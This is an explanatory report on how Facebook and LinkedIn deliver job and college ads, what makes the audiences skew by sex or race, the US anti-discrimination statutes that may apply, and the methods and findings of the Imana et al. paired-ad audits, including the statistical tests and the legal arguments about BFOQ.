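# Whether Skewed Ad Delivery Can Violate US Anti-Discrimination Law in Employment and Education, and What the Imana et al. Audits Argued

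## How platforms deliver ads and which discrimination laws may apply

Online platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn let an advertiser describe the audience it wants, and the platform's algorithms pick which members of that audience see the ad. The people who see it can differ sharply by sex, race or age from the audience the advertiser requested. Researchers call this measured difference skew, and it is not in itself a legal violation. Skew in ads for jobs and colleges raises a legal question because federal and state statutes forbid discrimination in employment and education, but Congress wrote the main federal ones long before platforms used algorithms to choose who sees an ad. Much of the technical evidence comes from three computer scientists, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, who tested job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering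 Job Ads* (2021) and college ads on Meta, Facebook's parent company, in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024).

In November 2019, Dolese Bros. Co., a construction supplier short of drivers, placed a video ad on Facebook for a truck-driving job in Oklahoma. It used a portal that does not let employers select by sex, age or race, and it had no preference for men. Over ten days, more than 20,000 people saw the ad, and 87% of them were men, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Ads Can Still Discriminate Against Women and Older Workers*. That figure alone does not establish what Facebook's software did, because part of the skew may have come from the company's own choices. The video featured a male driver, and Dolese had asked for users with interests suited to the work.

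Researchers at Northeastern University and Upturn, a nonprofit that studies digital inequities, ran a cleaner test the same year. They uploaded a demographically representative audience and advertised jobs to it with no further targeting. The people reached were 72% women for the supermarket job ad and 66% men for the artificial intelligence job ad.

### Targeting, delivery and the auction

An ad passes through two stages. In ad targeting, the advertiser chooses who is eligible to see the ad, using criteria such as place or interest, or by uploading a list of named people (a custom audience). The advertiser also supplies the text and image (the ad creative), sets a budget, and picks the result it wants the platform to maximize (the optimization objective). In ad delivery, the platform's algorithms decide which eligible people see the ad, because ad slots and budgets are limited. The advertiser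 takes no part in those individual choices.

When a user scrolls toward an ad space, Meta's system runs an auction among the ads whose target audiences include that user. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), an advertiser's bid is the amount it will pay for the action it wants, such as a click or a job application. The system multiplies the bid by the estimated action rate, a machine-learning prediction of how likely the user is to take that action. It also considers a quality score, which reflects such things as how often people hide the ad and whether its language is sensational. The ad with the highest total value wins the auction.

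In an invented example, a trucking company bids $20 per application, and the model estimates a 0.5% chance that Mark will apply and a 0.2% chance that Anna will. Multiplying the bid by the estimated action rate gives 10 cents for Mark and 4 cents for Anna. A shoe retailer's ad has the same quality score and comes out at 6 cents for both, so Mark sees the trucking ad and Anna sees the shoe ad. The model estimated that Anna was two-fifths as likely as Mark to apply, yet she had no chance of seeing the job ad in this slot. Other slots will have weaker competitors, so some people with Anna's profile will see the ad over the whole campaign. But because the ad with the highest value wins the entire slot, the auction can turn a moderate gap in predictions into a wide gap in audiences.

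Anna can miss a trucking ad even when the model rates her and Mark equally. If retailers pay more to reach women, the shoe ad might be worth 12 cents in her feed and 6 cents in his, so a trucking ad worth 10 cents in both would appear only in his. Imana and colleagues list this kind of competition, along with differences in who is online, among the causes of skew that neither the advertiser nor the platform directly controls.

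The advertiser's objective also affects who sees an ad. An employer can ask the platform to show the ad to as many people as possible (reach) or to get as many people as possible to act on it (conversions). If men and women differ in how readily they click on a given ad, asking the platform to maximize clicks can skew the audience by sex, even if the employer never considered sex.

### How a prediction can sort people without a field for sex or race

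Meta's models calculate the estimated action rate from records of people clicking ads, engaging with Pages and installing apps. They use patterns in these records to predict the next click. If men have clicked on trucking ads more often than women, any other trait those men share, such as an interest in diesel engines, will raise the predicted rate for other users who have it. A woman with a commercial license and no recorded interest in engines gets a low predicted rate. This can happen even if the model has no data on users' sex, because the interest works as a proxy, a data point that correlates with a protected characteristic and so stands in for it.

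Race can enter the same way. In a lawsuit over college ads, the Equal Rights Center (2025), a civil rights nonprofit in Washington, alleges that Meta can infer a user's race from home location, photographs, friends and membership in groups with names such as "DMV Black Entrepreneurs Network". The complaint also describes tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, that recorded students' clicks about their ethnicity. Access to such data does not prove that Meta's delivery model uses it.

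Imana and colleagues suggest how ad delivery can become racially skewed without the platform explicitly inferring anyone's race. Platforms score an ad's relevance to a user partly from the behavior of "similar" users. For-profit colleges have historically aimed their recruiting at racial minorities, so a Black user may get a higher relevance score for such a college because other Black users interacted with it earlier, or because similar schools targeted them.

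An ad's audience can still be skewed by sex after the sensitive fields are removed. After a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook offered employers a tool that took an uploaded list of people and found others like them without using age, gender or zip code. The Northeastern and Upturn researchers gave it one list of more than 11,000 Facebook employees and another of more than 11,000 random Americans, then ran the same generic job ad to both resulting audiences. Men made up 88% of the people who saw the ad in the employee version and 54% in the other, which shows that the remaining data still contained a lot of information about sex. The experiment tested targeting rather than the auction, and Meta has since withdrawn the tool for job ads.

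Meta has worked to remove features that use or name protected characteristics from the models that deliver housing, employment and credit ads in the United States and Canada. But in *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023), it acknowledged that people's interests and activity "could affect how ads are distributed to different demographic groups" even without demographic targeting. It is harder to determine which of these differences the law forbids. Meta gives the example of women who see few role models in physics, express less interest in physics careers and therefore see fewer ads for them. Showing them fewer ads could be described as respecting a preference or as passing on a disadvantage, and the prediction of their interest would be accurate either way.

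### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law has two main theories of discrimination. One, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and the plaintiff must prove intent. In September 2019, for example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, found that seven employers had broken the law by excluding women and older workers from seeing their job ads on Facebook. The employers chose these exclusions themselves when targeting the ads, so intent was not hard to show.

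Disparate impact is an unjustified unequal effect of a neutral practice, and the plaintiff does not have to prove intent. In the classic example, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. The requirements disproportionately kept out Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that the practice violated federal law even though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. The employer's main defense is business necessity, meaning that the practice is job-related and consistent with a real business need. A plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which serves the same need with a smaller disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

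The Dolese ad looks more like *Griggs* than like the seven employers' ads, because nobody told Facebook to show it to men, and a rule of showing an ad to the people most likely to respond is neutral on its face. Imana and colleagues therefore framed their study of college ads around disparate impact, which concerns the outcome, whatever its cause. Plaintiffs also plead intent, arguing that an algorithm that sorts people by race or a close proxy for race treats them differently because of race.

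### The statutes

Title VII is the main federal law on job discrimination, and it permits both kinds of claim. The amended text, in EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, forbids discrimination because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It covers employers with fifteen or more employees, labor unions, training programs and employment agencies. It defines an employment agency as anyone who regularly undertakes to procure workers for employers or job opportunities for workers, whether or not they are paid for doing so. An employer may not refuse to hire someone because of a protected characteristic, or classify applicants in a way that tends to deprive them of opportunities for that reason. A separate provision forbids job ads that indicate a preference for one group. A narrow exception, the bona fide occupational qualification, applies to jobs that require a particular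 sex, religion or national origin, but never to race.

The federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims. In September 2025 the EEOC ordered its field offices to close all pending investigations of disparate-impact charges by the end of the month, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department issued the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a legal opinion for the executive branch that limits the theory to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". By October 2026 the White House was reviewing a proposal to rescind the EEOC's long-standing hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The statute has not been repealed, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under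 Title VII and state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), but they are unlikely to get federal help.

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers aged 40 and over. It applies to employers with at least twenty employees, employment agencies, and unions. The Supreme Court has allowed a weaker form of disparate-impact claim under the act, in which an employer can defend itself by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have held that only existing employees, not job applicants, can bring such claims, which is a serious obstacle for someone who never saw an ad. The nonprofit Real Women in Trucking nonetheless invoked both this act and Title VII in a 2022 charge against Meta at the EEOC, according to its lawyers at Gupta Wessler. Claims Journal's *Facebook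 Job Ads Illegally Discriminate, Female Truckers Say* (2022) reported that the charge described job ads whose audiences were more than 99% male or more than 99% under 55, though the employers had asked for all ages and genders.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, including most colleges. It does not clearly cover a platform that sells them ads. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private plaintiffs have been able to sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. Federal agencies used to enforce their own regulations against unequal effects, but the Justice Department rescinded its rule in December 2025, and the Education Department did the same in July 2026, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported.

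Section 1981, which comes from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts that white citizens have. It applies to private companies of any size and covers contracts for schooling as well as work, so a plaintiff does not have to show that a platform is an employer or takes federal money. But it covers only discrimination based on race, not sex or age. The plaintiff must also prove that the discrimination was intentional and that they would not have lost the contract if race had played no part.

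State and local laws often reach further. The D.C. Human Rights Act forbids discrimination in public accommodations (broadly, businesses and services open to the public) and protects more characteristics than the federal statutes do, including personal appearance. The Equal Rights Center sued Meta under this act in February 2025. It accuses Meta of steering users to different opportunities by race, by showing for-profit college ads disproportionately to Black users and public college ads disproportionately to white users. The Center challenges this conduct under two theories, as intentional discrimination and as a neutral practice with a discriminatory effect.

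### What a plaintiff has to establish

Under any of these laws, a case against a platform over skewed delivery requires, among other things, a disparity that the platform caused and a defendant whom the statute covers. The 87% figure for Dolese is not enough to show that Meta caused the disparity, because Dolese's choice of interests, the man in the video or competing bids for women's attention might account for some of it. As for coverage, Dolese is plainly an employer, but Meta chose the audience, and Meta was not hiring truck drivers.

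The plaintiff then has to show either an unlawful effect (disparate impact) or an unlawful intent (disparate treatment), depending on the statute. A disparate-impact claim has to survive the platform's justification for the practice. Disparate treatment requires proof that the platform selected people because of race, sex or age. Finally, the platform must not be immune. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that others provide. Platforms invoke it because advertisers write the ads, and plaintiffs respond that they are suing over the platform's own choice of who sees those ads.

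## How an outside auditor measures skew and traces it to the platform

An outside auditor cannot see a platform's code, its user data or the scores it assigns users, but can buy ads and read the platform's report on who saw them, as any advertiser can. Several causes together determine who saw the ads, and Imana and colleagues sort these causes into four groups in their 2021 audit of job ads.

Four factors can skew an ad's delivery. Three are the advertiser's targeting, the objective it picks, and confounders, which are conditions that neither the advertiser nor the platform sets, such as who is online that day and what rival advertisers are bidding. The fourth is the platform's own optimization, meaning the choices its algorithm makes to raise engagement, relevance or revenue.

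A plaintiff suing a platform needs evidence about optimization in particular, so the auditor has to hold other causes of skew constant and see whether a difference in delivery remains.

### Why the early studies could not single out the platform

Researchers had long tested landlords and employers for discrimination by changing the person and keeping the opportunity the same. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes large audits that the federal housing department sponsored in the 1970s, in which real people went through the process of seeking a home. Later researchers sent employers fictitious résumés that varied the applicant's apparent race or sex. Early studies of online ads borrowed this design, varying the name someone searched for or the sex of a simulated user and recording which ads appeared.

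Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, searched for 2,184 names on Google and on the Reuters news site, which carried Google's ads. Many searches brought up ads for Instant Checkmate, which sells public records, and some of these ads suggested that the person had been arrested. On Reuters, the word "arrest" appeared in 60% of the company's ads for first names given mostly to Black babies and 48% of those for first names given mostly to white babies. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for the name.

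Sweeney could not determine the cause. Instant Checkmate might have supplied arrest ads more often for Black names, though the company said it gave Google the same text for groups of last names. Or it might have supplied the same ads for all names, and people might have clicked on the arrest version more often for Black names. Google's system gradually favors whichever wording gets the most clicks, so it would then have shown the arrest version more often for those names.

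Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, ran 1,000 simulated users. They set half to male and half to female on Google's ad settings page, sent them all to employment websites, and collected the ads they received on the Times of India's site. Google showed ads for a coaching service promising executive jobs at "$200k+" 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. The coaching service might have targeted men, or Google's system might have directed the ads to them, and Datta and colleagues wrote that they could not assign responsibility. When they repeated the experiment two months later, these ads appeared only 48 times, all to simulated men, which was too few for a statistically significant result.

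Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found that fewer women than men saw an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral. They traced this gap to ad prices. Advertisers especially want to reach younger women, so showing ads to them costs more, and an algorithm that only maximizes views for the money will show a neutral ad mostly to men. But with a single ad, an auditor cannot tell how much of the gap came from rival bids and how much from the platform's estimate of who would be interested.

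### Running two ads at the same time

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found a way to separate the two. They first confirmed the price effect on Facebook by running identical ads to the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The share of men among those who saw the ads fell from over 55% at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones. Since budget alone could skew delivery, they kept it the same for all the ads they compared in later experiments.

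Next, Ali and colleagues ran an ad about bodybuilding and an ad about cosmetics at the same time, to an audience they had not selected by sex. On average, men made up more than 75% of the people who saw the bodybuilding ad, and women made up more than 90% of those who saw the cosmetics ad. Both ads faced the same rival bidders and the same mix of people online, so neither factor could explain the difference. When the researchers stripped the ads down and restored one element at a time, the headline and text made little difference, but the picture brought back almost the whole gap.

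Two further experiments make it unlikely that users caused the gap by clicking on one ad and ignoring the other until the system adjusted. In one, the researchers swapped the two ads' pictures after six and a half hours. The audiences nearly reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before. In the other, they made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while the file still contained the image. When the ads targeted all US adults, the audience was about 60% men for stereotypically male pictures and about 45% men for stereotypically female ones, whether or not the pictures were visible. Since people could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, Facebook's software was evidently classifying the images and predicting who would like them.

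The researchers also advertised eleven kinds of job to one audience. Their ads for lumber work reached over 90% men and over 70% white users, while their ads for janitors reached over 65% women and over 75% Black users. If Facebook's system had ignored the ads' content, each ad would have reached a similar mix of people, though not necessarily one evenly split by gender or race. Facebook could still argue that it was matching ads to people with suitable experience, since lumber work and cleaning are different jobs. Imana and colleagues later addressed that defense by pairing ads for similar jobs at different employers.

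In a paired-ad audit, the auditor targets the same people with matched ads. This reverses the design of older housing audits, which send matched people to the same landlord. The auditor doesn't need fake accounts, which most platforms forbid, and can observe the platform's decisions about real users with real histories.

### Working out who saw each ad

The auditor also has to know the sex or race of the people each ad reached. At the time of the audits, Facebook reported sex but not race, and LinkedIn reported neither. But both reported location, so the researchers built audiences in which a person's location indicated their sex or race.

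Imana et al. started with North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's name, address, sex, race and age. To measure delivery by race on Meta, an auditor can use media markets, which are groups of counties that receive the same television stations. The auditor uploads Black voters from the Raleigh market and white voters from the Charlotte market together as one custom audience. Meta finds the users who match the list and later reports how many people saw the ad in each market. If it reports 300 people in Raleigh and 200 in Charlotte, the auditor infers that 60% of the people who saw the ad were Black.

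LinkedIn reports location by county, so to measure skew by sex, Imana and colleagues took men from half of the state's counties and women from the other half. They uploaded about 790,000 to 950,000 names at a time. LinkedIn matched about 12% of them to accounts, which left an audience of roughly 100,000 people.

Location is an imperfect guide to a viewer's race, because people travel or move without updating their address in the voter file. About 10% of the views that Ali and colleagues paid for came from outside their chosen markets, and they could not assign a race to those viewers. That share stayed about the same across ads, so it is unlikely to explain a difference between two ads.

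Local tastes are a more serious problem. People in Wilmington might be looking for cheap houses and people in Charlotte for luxury rentals, whatever their race. If all the white users in an audience lived in Charlotte, local demand for luxury rentals would look like racial skew. The researchers therefore repeated their tests with the regions swapped, so that the white users came from the places that had supplied the Black users, and vice versa. Suppose race accounts for a six-point gap between two ads and place adds another four. The original audience would show a gap of ten points and the swapped audience a gap of two, because the effect of place reverses. The average of the two gaps is six points, the part due to race.

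Both ads in a pair have the same budget, objective and schedule. Imana and colleagues gave each ad a $50 budget and ran it for up to a day. When they repeated a test, they generally drew a new but equivalent set of voters, in case the platform had learned from an earlier run who was likely to respond.

### Comparing the two audiences

An outside auditor compares the audiences of two paired ads with each other, not with an even split, because the auditor does not know what audience an even-handed platform would have produced. One group may have more Facebook accounts, spend more time online that day or attract higher bids from other advertisers. Any of these conditions could explain why both ads in a pair reach audiences that are 60% Black, and each would affect both ads alike. In their 2024 audit of college ads, Imana and colleagues therefore treat equal shares as no skew, even when neither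 is 50%. If one ad reaches an audience that is 60% Black and the other reaches one that is 50% Black, they attribute the difference to the platform's algorithm.

This comparison can miss discrimination. If a platform showed two driving jobs mainly to men because both were driving jobs, the gender shares for the two ads would match and the auditor would measure no skew. Equal shares show only that the platform treated the two ads alike, and it could still have treated men and women differently.

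Unequal shares are not conclusive either, because two ads will rarely reach exactly the same mix of people even on a fair platform. To judge whether chance could explain a gap, the researchers use a Z-test for the difference between two proportions:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are women's shares of the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes, and p is women's share of both audiences combined. The denominator is the standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce. Z is the measured gap divided by the standard error. If both ads had the same underlying mix of men and women, Z would fall above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, so the researchers call a gap that large statistically significant.

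Imana and colleagues published the counts for two delivery-driver ads on LinkedIn, one for the pizza chain Domino's and one for the grocery service Instacart.

| Ad | Views by men | Views by women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's | 241 | 233 | 49.2% |
| Instacart | 194 | 232 | 54.5% |

The gap between the two shares is 5.30 percentage points. Women account for 465 of the 900 views, or 51.7%. With that figure and the two audience sizes, the formula gives a standard error of 3.34 points. Dividing 5.30 by 3.34 gives a Z of about 1.59, which is below 1.96. If LinkedIn had treated both ads alike, chance would have produced a gap at least this large about 11% of the time.

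Samples this small can easily miss a real difference, so the result does not show that LinkedIn treated the ads alike. The measured gap would have to exceed about 6.5 points to count as significant. The test would miss a true gap of five points about two times in three, and it would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about nine points.

The counts also omit many views because LinkedIn hides the location of viewers in any county where two or fewer people saw an ad. This removed more than 40% of the views of each driver ad. Imana and colleagues argue that the missing views do not significantly distort their conclusions, assuming that the balance of men and women is similar across the state's counties. The table also counts views rather than people, so a person who saw an ad three times may appear in it three times. The Z-test assumes that the observations are independent, and only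 LinkedIn has the data to check this.

In the 2024 audit, Imana and colleagues counted each person once per ad. They also used a lower threshold of 1.64, because they had predicted which ad in each pair would reach more Black users and tested only for a gap in that direction. The LinkedIn gap would have fallen just short of that threshold as well. Running more tests makes it more likely that one will pass the threshold by chance, so they also checked their results against a stricter standard that accounts for the number of tests.

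### When the auditor has to infer race

Only a few states record race in their public voter files. Elsewhere an auditor has to estimate it, commonly from a person's surname and where they live, and the estimates can be poor. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, tested a standard method on 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew. They gave people a racial label when the estimated probability was above 50%. Of the people they labeled Black, 47% were white, and of those they labeled white, 14% were Black.

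They proved that, under their assumptions, such errors always make skew look smaller, though they had expected the errors to hide skew in some cases and exaggerate it in others. Suppose a platform shows a neutral ad to 10% of everyone in an audience that is half Black and half white, and shows a job ad to 8% of the Black users and 12% of the white users. With correct labels, Black users make up 50% of the neutral ad's audience and 40% of the job ad's, a gap of ten points. With the error rates above, the auditor would measure a gap of only about three points, because each labeled group includes people of both races, which makes the two groups look more alike. If the platform shows each ad to Black and white users at the same rate, the expected gap remains zero despite the errors.

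This asymmetry would help a plaintiff, because a platform could not easily dismiss a measured gap by arguing that the racial labels were unreliable. A finding of no gap would be weak evidence if it relied on inferred race. The proof assumes, however, that the algorithm's skew follows people's true race. If the algorithm instead responded to surnames or neighborhoods, the same clues the auditor used, errors in the labels could exaggerate racial skew.

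Imana and colleagues also propose a correction. An auditor can measure the error rates on voters whose race is known, use them to estimate how many Black and white people saw each ad, and repeat the Z-test with those estimates. They tested this in simulations with an audience of 10,000 and about 650 views per ad. When the platform showed the job ad to Black users at between about 74% and 92% of the normal rate, the uncorrected test missed the skew and the corrected test detected it. But a correction that enlarges the measured gap also enlarges its random noise, which the ordinary Z-test does not account for. A platform's expert witness could fairly object that the corrected test may report skew where there is none. The audits of job and college ads avoid this problem because they used the sex and race listed in North Carolina's voter records.

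### What the auditor cannot learn from outside

An ad audit measures only whether a person sees an ad, a step that comes long before an interview. Traditional studies of hiring follow applicants further, but usually stop at the invitation to interview. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 such studies, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the interview stage. Without users' profiles, an ad auditor also cannot check whether qualified women were as likely to see a job ad as equally qualified men.

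The auditor also cannot identify which data led to a gap. The algorithm might use a record of users' race or sex, a proxy such as their interests, or their past clicks on similar ads, and any of these could produce the same figures in the platform's report. Ali and colleagues could not say which features of their job ads caused the skew, and they warned that other employers' ads for the same jobs might reach different audiences.

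An outside auditor also can't determine the designers' reasons. The auditor would measure the same gap whether engineers knew about it and accepted it or never looked for one. A plaintiff who has to prove intent would need other evidence, such as the company's internal documents.

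## The 2021 audit of job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn

Facebook could have defended the skewed delivery of the job ads that Ali and colleagues ran in 2019 by saying that its system might have been looking for suitable candidates, since employment law lets employers prefer people who can do the job. That possible defense was one reason Korolova returned to job ads, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). In their 2021 audit, Imana and colleagues tested whether the skew would persist between jobs that require the same qualifications. They reasoned that finding such skew would bring audits "one step closer to potential use by regulators".

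### Pairing similar jobs at different employers

The researchers did not have access to users' work histories, so they controlled for qualifications by advertising two jobs with similar requirements to the same people at the same time. For example, delivering pizza and delivering groceries both require a driver's license, and anyone who could do one job could presumably do the other. A platform that selected people only by their qualifications should show both ads to about the same mix of men and women.

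Imana and colleagues explain this with three nested groups. A is the audience the advertiser targets, Q is the part of A that the platform's algorithm rates as qualified, and O is the part of Q that is online while the ads run. Women's share of each ad's viewers should equal their share of O, so the two ads should reach the same proportion of women. Q is the least certain of the three, because the auditor controls the target list and the timing but has to assume from the similarity of the jobs that the algorithm rates the same people as qualified for both.

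The two employers also needed workforces with different proportions of men and women, an imbalance the researchers call de facto skew. An algorithm trained on past behavior might treat two male-dominated employers alike, and the test would then find no difference between their ads. Contrasting employers also let the researchers predict the direction of any gap before they ran the ads. If the algorithm had learned the existing pattern, it would show the ad from the employer with more women to relatively more women.

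They settled on three pairs:

- **Delivery drivers.** At Domino's, 98% of drivers were men. At Instacart, more than half were women.
- **Software engineers.** Women held 35% of technical jobs at Netflix. At the chipmaker Nvidia they made up 19% of all employees and perhaps as little as 14% of technical staff.
- **Sales associates.** Women filled 62% of these jobs in jewelry stores and 17.9% in car dealerships. Reeds Jewelers and Leith Automotive, which both had openings in North Carolina, stood in for the two industries.

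The workforce figures vary in quality. The one for Domino's comes from a British gender pay-gap report for 2018, though the ads were for drivers in North Carolina. The 14% for Nvidia is a third party's estimate. For Reeds and Leith, the researchers had no company figures and used national figures for each industry. These weaknesses affect the prediction but not the measured gaps in delivery, which come from the platforms' own reports. For the prediction, the researchers needed only the order to be right, for example that Instacart had more women than Domino's.

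### How the researchers ran the ads

All the ads ran in February 2021, and the researchers declared them to the platforms as job ads. Each pair went to three audiences on each platform, which gives nine comparisons per platform. The study cost close to $5,000.

For this first round, Imana and colleagues chose the conversion objective because they assumed that most employers want applicants. On LinkedIn, they used an option that shows an ad to the people most likely to view or click on it. On Facebook, they asked for people likely to take an action on the employer's site, such as submitting an application. Both platforms set the bids automatically.

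Each ad linked to a real opening. Both jobs in a pair were in the same state, so that a reluctance to move would affect the two ads equally. This mattered most for the engineering ads, because the jobs were in the San Francisco area and the audience was in North Carolina. The pictures showed a company logo or an office, to avoid the effect Ali and colleagues had found with stereotyped images. On Facebook, the driver and sales ads used phrases adapted from the real job descriptions. Because a phrase might appeal more to one sex, the researchers also ran the Facebook engineering ads with generic headlines, and the results were similar.

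The ads in each pair still had to differ in the employer's name and logo. Facebook's system could have responded to the brand itself, to the people who had engaged with it before, or to the linked page, and the audit cannot separate these effects. However, a real employer's ad would involve all three without the employer considering sex, so any gap they caused would still be one the employer had not asked for.

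### Results on the two platforms

On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant gap in the predicted direction. Relatively more men saw the ads for Domino's, Nvidia and Leith, and relatively more women saw those for Instacart, Netflix and Reeds. Facebook had promised almost two years earlier to change how it handled job ads, but Korolova told MIT Technology Review that she saw no noticeable change in delivery since the 2019 study.

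On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant gap. The exception was one of the three sales runs, which Imana and colleagues describe inconsistently. They write that its gap ran opposite to their prediction, but also that more women saw the Reeds Jewelers ad, which is what they had predicted. Their published counts for a different sales run do go against the prediction, although that gap was not significant. Women accounted for 52.5% of views of the car dealership's ad and 46.4% of views of the jeweler's.

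The exceptional run is weak evidence of skew in either direction. The highest Z-score among the LinkedIn sales runs was 2.15, just above the threshold of 1.96. If LinkedIn had treated every pair alike, at least one of nine independent comparisons would still cross that threshold about 37% of the time.

The sales ads on Facebook had Z-scores of 11 or more. Z rises with the number of views as well as with the size of the gap, so these scores don't mean that Facebook's gap was five times as wide as LinkedIn's. The LinkedIn sales ads drew only 349 to 521 views each, while many ads in the study drew several thousand, so the LinkedIn tests could more easily have missed a real skew. For the engineer ads, at least, the published counts show no sign of one. In the run with reported figures, women's shares of the Nvidia and Netflix audiences differed by half a percentage point.

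Korolova suggested that the contrast might arise because LinkedIn was doing more to suppress bias or because Facebook was better at picking up cues from the real world (MarketBeat, 2021). LinkedIn had built fairness measures into some of its recommendation systems, but Imana and colleagues knew of no public claim that it had done so for ads.

### Asking for reach instead of applicants

The conversion objective gives Facebook a defense, because an employer that chooses it is asking the platform to find people who are likely to apply. If men are more likely than women to click on a Domino's ad, Facebook can say that it did what its customer wanted.

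To test this, Imana and colleagues ran the three ad pairs on Facebook again, with three audiences for each pair, but used the reach objective, which only maximizes the number of viewers. The table shows how many comparisons, out of three, had a significant gap.

| Pair | Facebook, conversions | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's and Instacart | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Nvidia and Netflix | 3 | 3 | 0 |
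| Leith and Reeds | 3 | 2 | 1 |

For all three kinds of job, the gap was narrower with the reach objective than with the conversion objective, but it did not disappear. The narrowing is less certain than the gaps themselves, because the two ads in each pair ran at the same time, while the reach and conversion rounds ran at different times. Changes in rival bids or in who was online could explain part of the narrowing.

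The remaining skew is hard to blame on the advertiser. A system that only looked for the cheapest available viewers would treat an ad for pizza delivery and an ad for grocery delivery the same way. Facebook's system evidently still used the content of the ad, or something linked to it, to choose between people. Korolova told The Intercept (2021) that users' past behavior might be the cause, for instance if men had clicked more often on similar ads. She added that in that case Facebook "may be overruling advertiser desires for broad and diverse outreach" to serve its own long-term business interests.

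Imana and colleagues argue that when the advertiser asks only for reach, the platform is responsible for any discrimination. They are more cautious about conversions, where both parties have made a choice that affects who sees the ad. Even there, they point out, the platform alone decides how its algorithm works and what data go into it, and it knows that the ad is for a job. They suggest that the platform may have a duty to prevent the skew or to stop offering such objectives for job ads.

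The argument about reach is persuasive as an explanation of cause, but legal responsibility also depends on whether the statute covers the platform and whether Section 230 shields it. Plaintiffs also face a practical difficulty. The gaps were wider under the objective that the researchers expect most employers to choose, and under that objective Facebook can most plausibly point to the employer's instructions.

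### The legal argument

Imana and colleagues based their account of the law on *Discrimination in Online Personalization* (2018), an earlier legal analysis of Google's ads. Their argument has five steps.

1. Title VII forbids job advertising that discriminates or shows a preference by sex or race. The researchers interpret this as covering the outcomes of ad delivery as well as the actions of advertisers.
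2. Title VII lets advertisers show a preference based on a bona fide occupational qualification (BFOQ), which they describe as a requirement necessary to carry out a job. A platform could use this exception to argue that skewed delivery merely reflects qualifications.
3. The two jobs in each pair have similar requirements, so qualifications cannot explain a difference in who saw the ads.
4. The ads in each pair shared an audience, a budget and a schedule, so neither targeting nor competition can explain the difference either. It must come from the platform's algorithm.
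5. Facebook's algorithms therefore "may be responsible for unlawful discriminatory outcomes".

The researchers write "may" because they consider it unclear whether Title VII applies to ad platforms at all, and they discuss the qualification defense only "to the extent that" it does. They say they advocate no legal position on who should be responsible for skew that results from the advertiser's objective.

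Imana and colleagues added some of this caution after publication. In the conference proceedings version, they did not mention the doubt about Title VII's scope, and they wrote that their method could "eliminate the possibility" of a platform using qualifications as a legal argument. They later revised the passage, explaining in a footnote that their understanding of the legal issues had improved. Other passages remained firmer. In describing their method, for example, they say that if relatively more women saw the Instacart ad, they would conclude that the algorithm is discriminatory. MIT Technology Review went further, writing that excluding women in this way "would be illegal under US employment law".

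### Where the BFOQ defense fits, and where it does not

The second step is wrong about the defense. A bona fide occupational qualification (BFOQ) excuses open selection by sex where the job requires it. A driver's license or two years of sales experience is a qualification in the everyday sense but not a BFOQ, because an employer that asks for one is not selecting by sex.

The Supreme Court dealt with both kinds of requirement in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). Alabama required its prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. The rule did not mention sex, but it would have excluded about 41% of American women and fewer than 1% of men. The Court treated this as disparate impact and rejected the rule because the state had offered no evidence that height and weight measured the strength the job needed. Alabama also had a regulation that kept women out of posts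 in close contact with inmates in its maximum-security prisons for men. Because this regulation selected guards by sex, the state needed the BFOQ defense. The Court accepted that defense because of the unusual violence in those prisons, but described the exception as extremely narrow.

To use this defense for the Domino's ad, Facebook would have to say that it chose men because few or no women can deliver pizza. That claim about the job would be absurd, and Facebook would be conceding that it had selected people by sex. The defense is never available for race.

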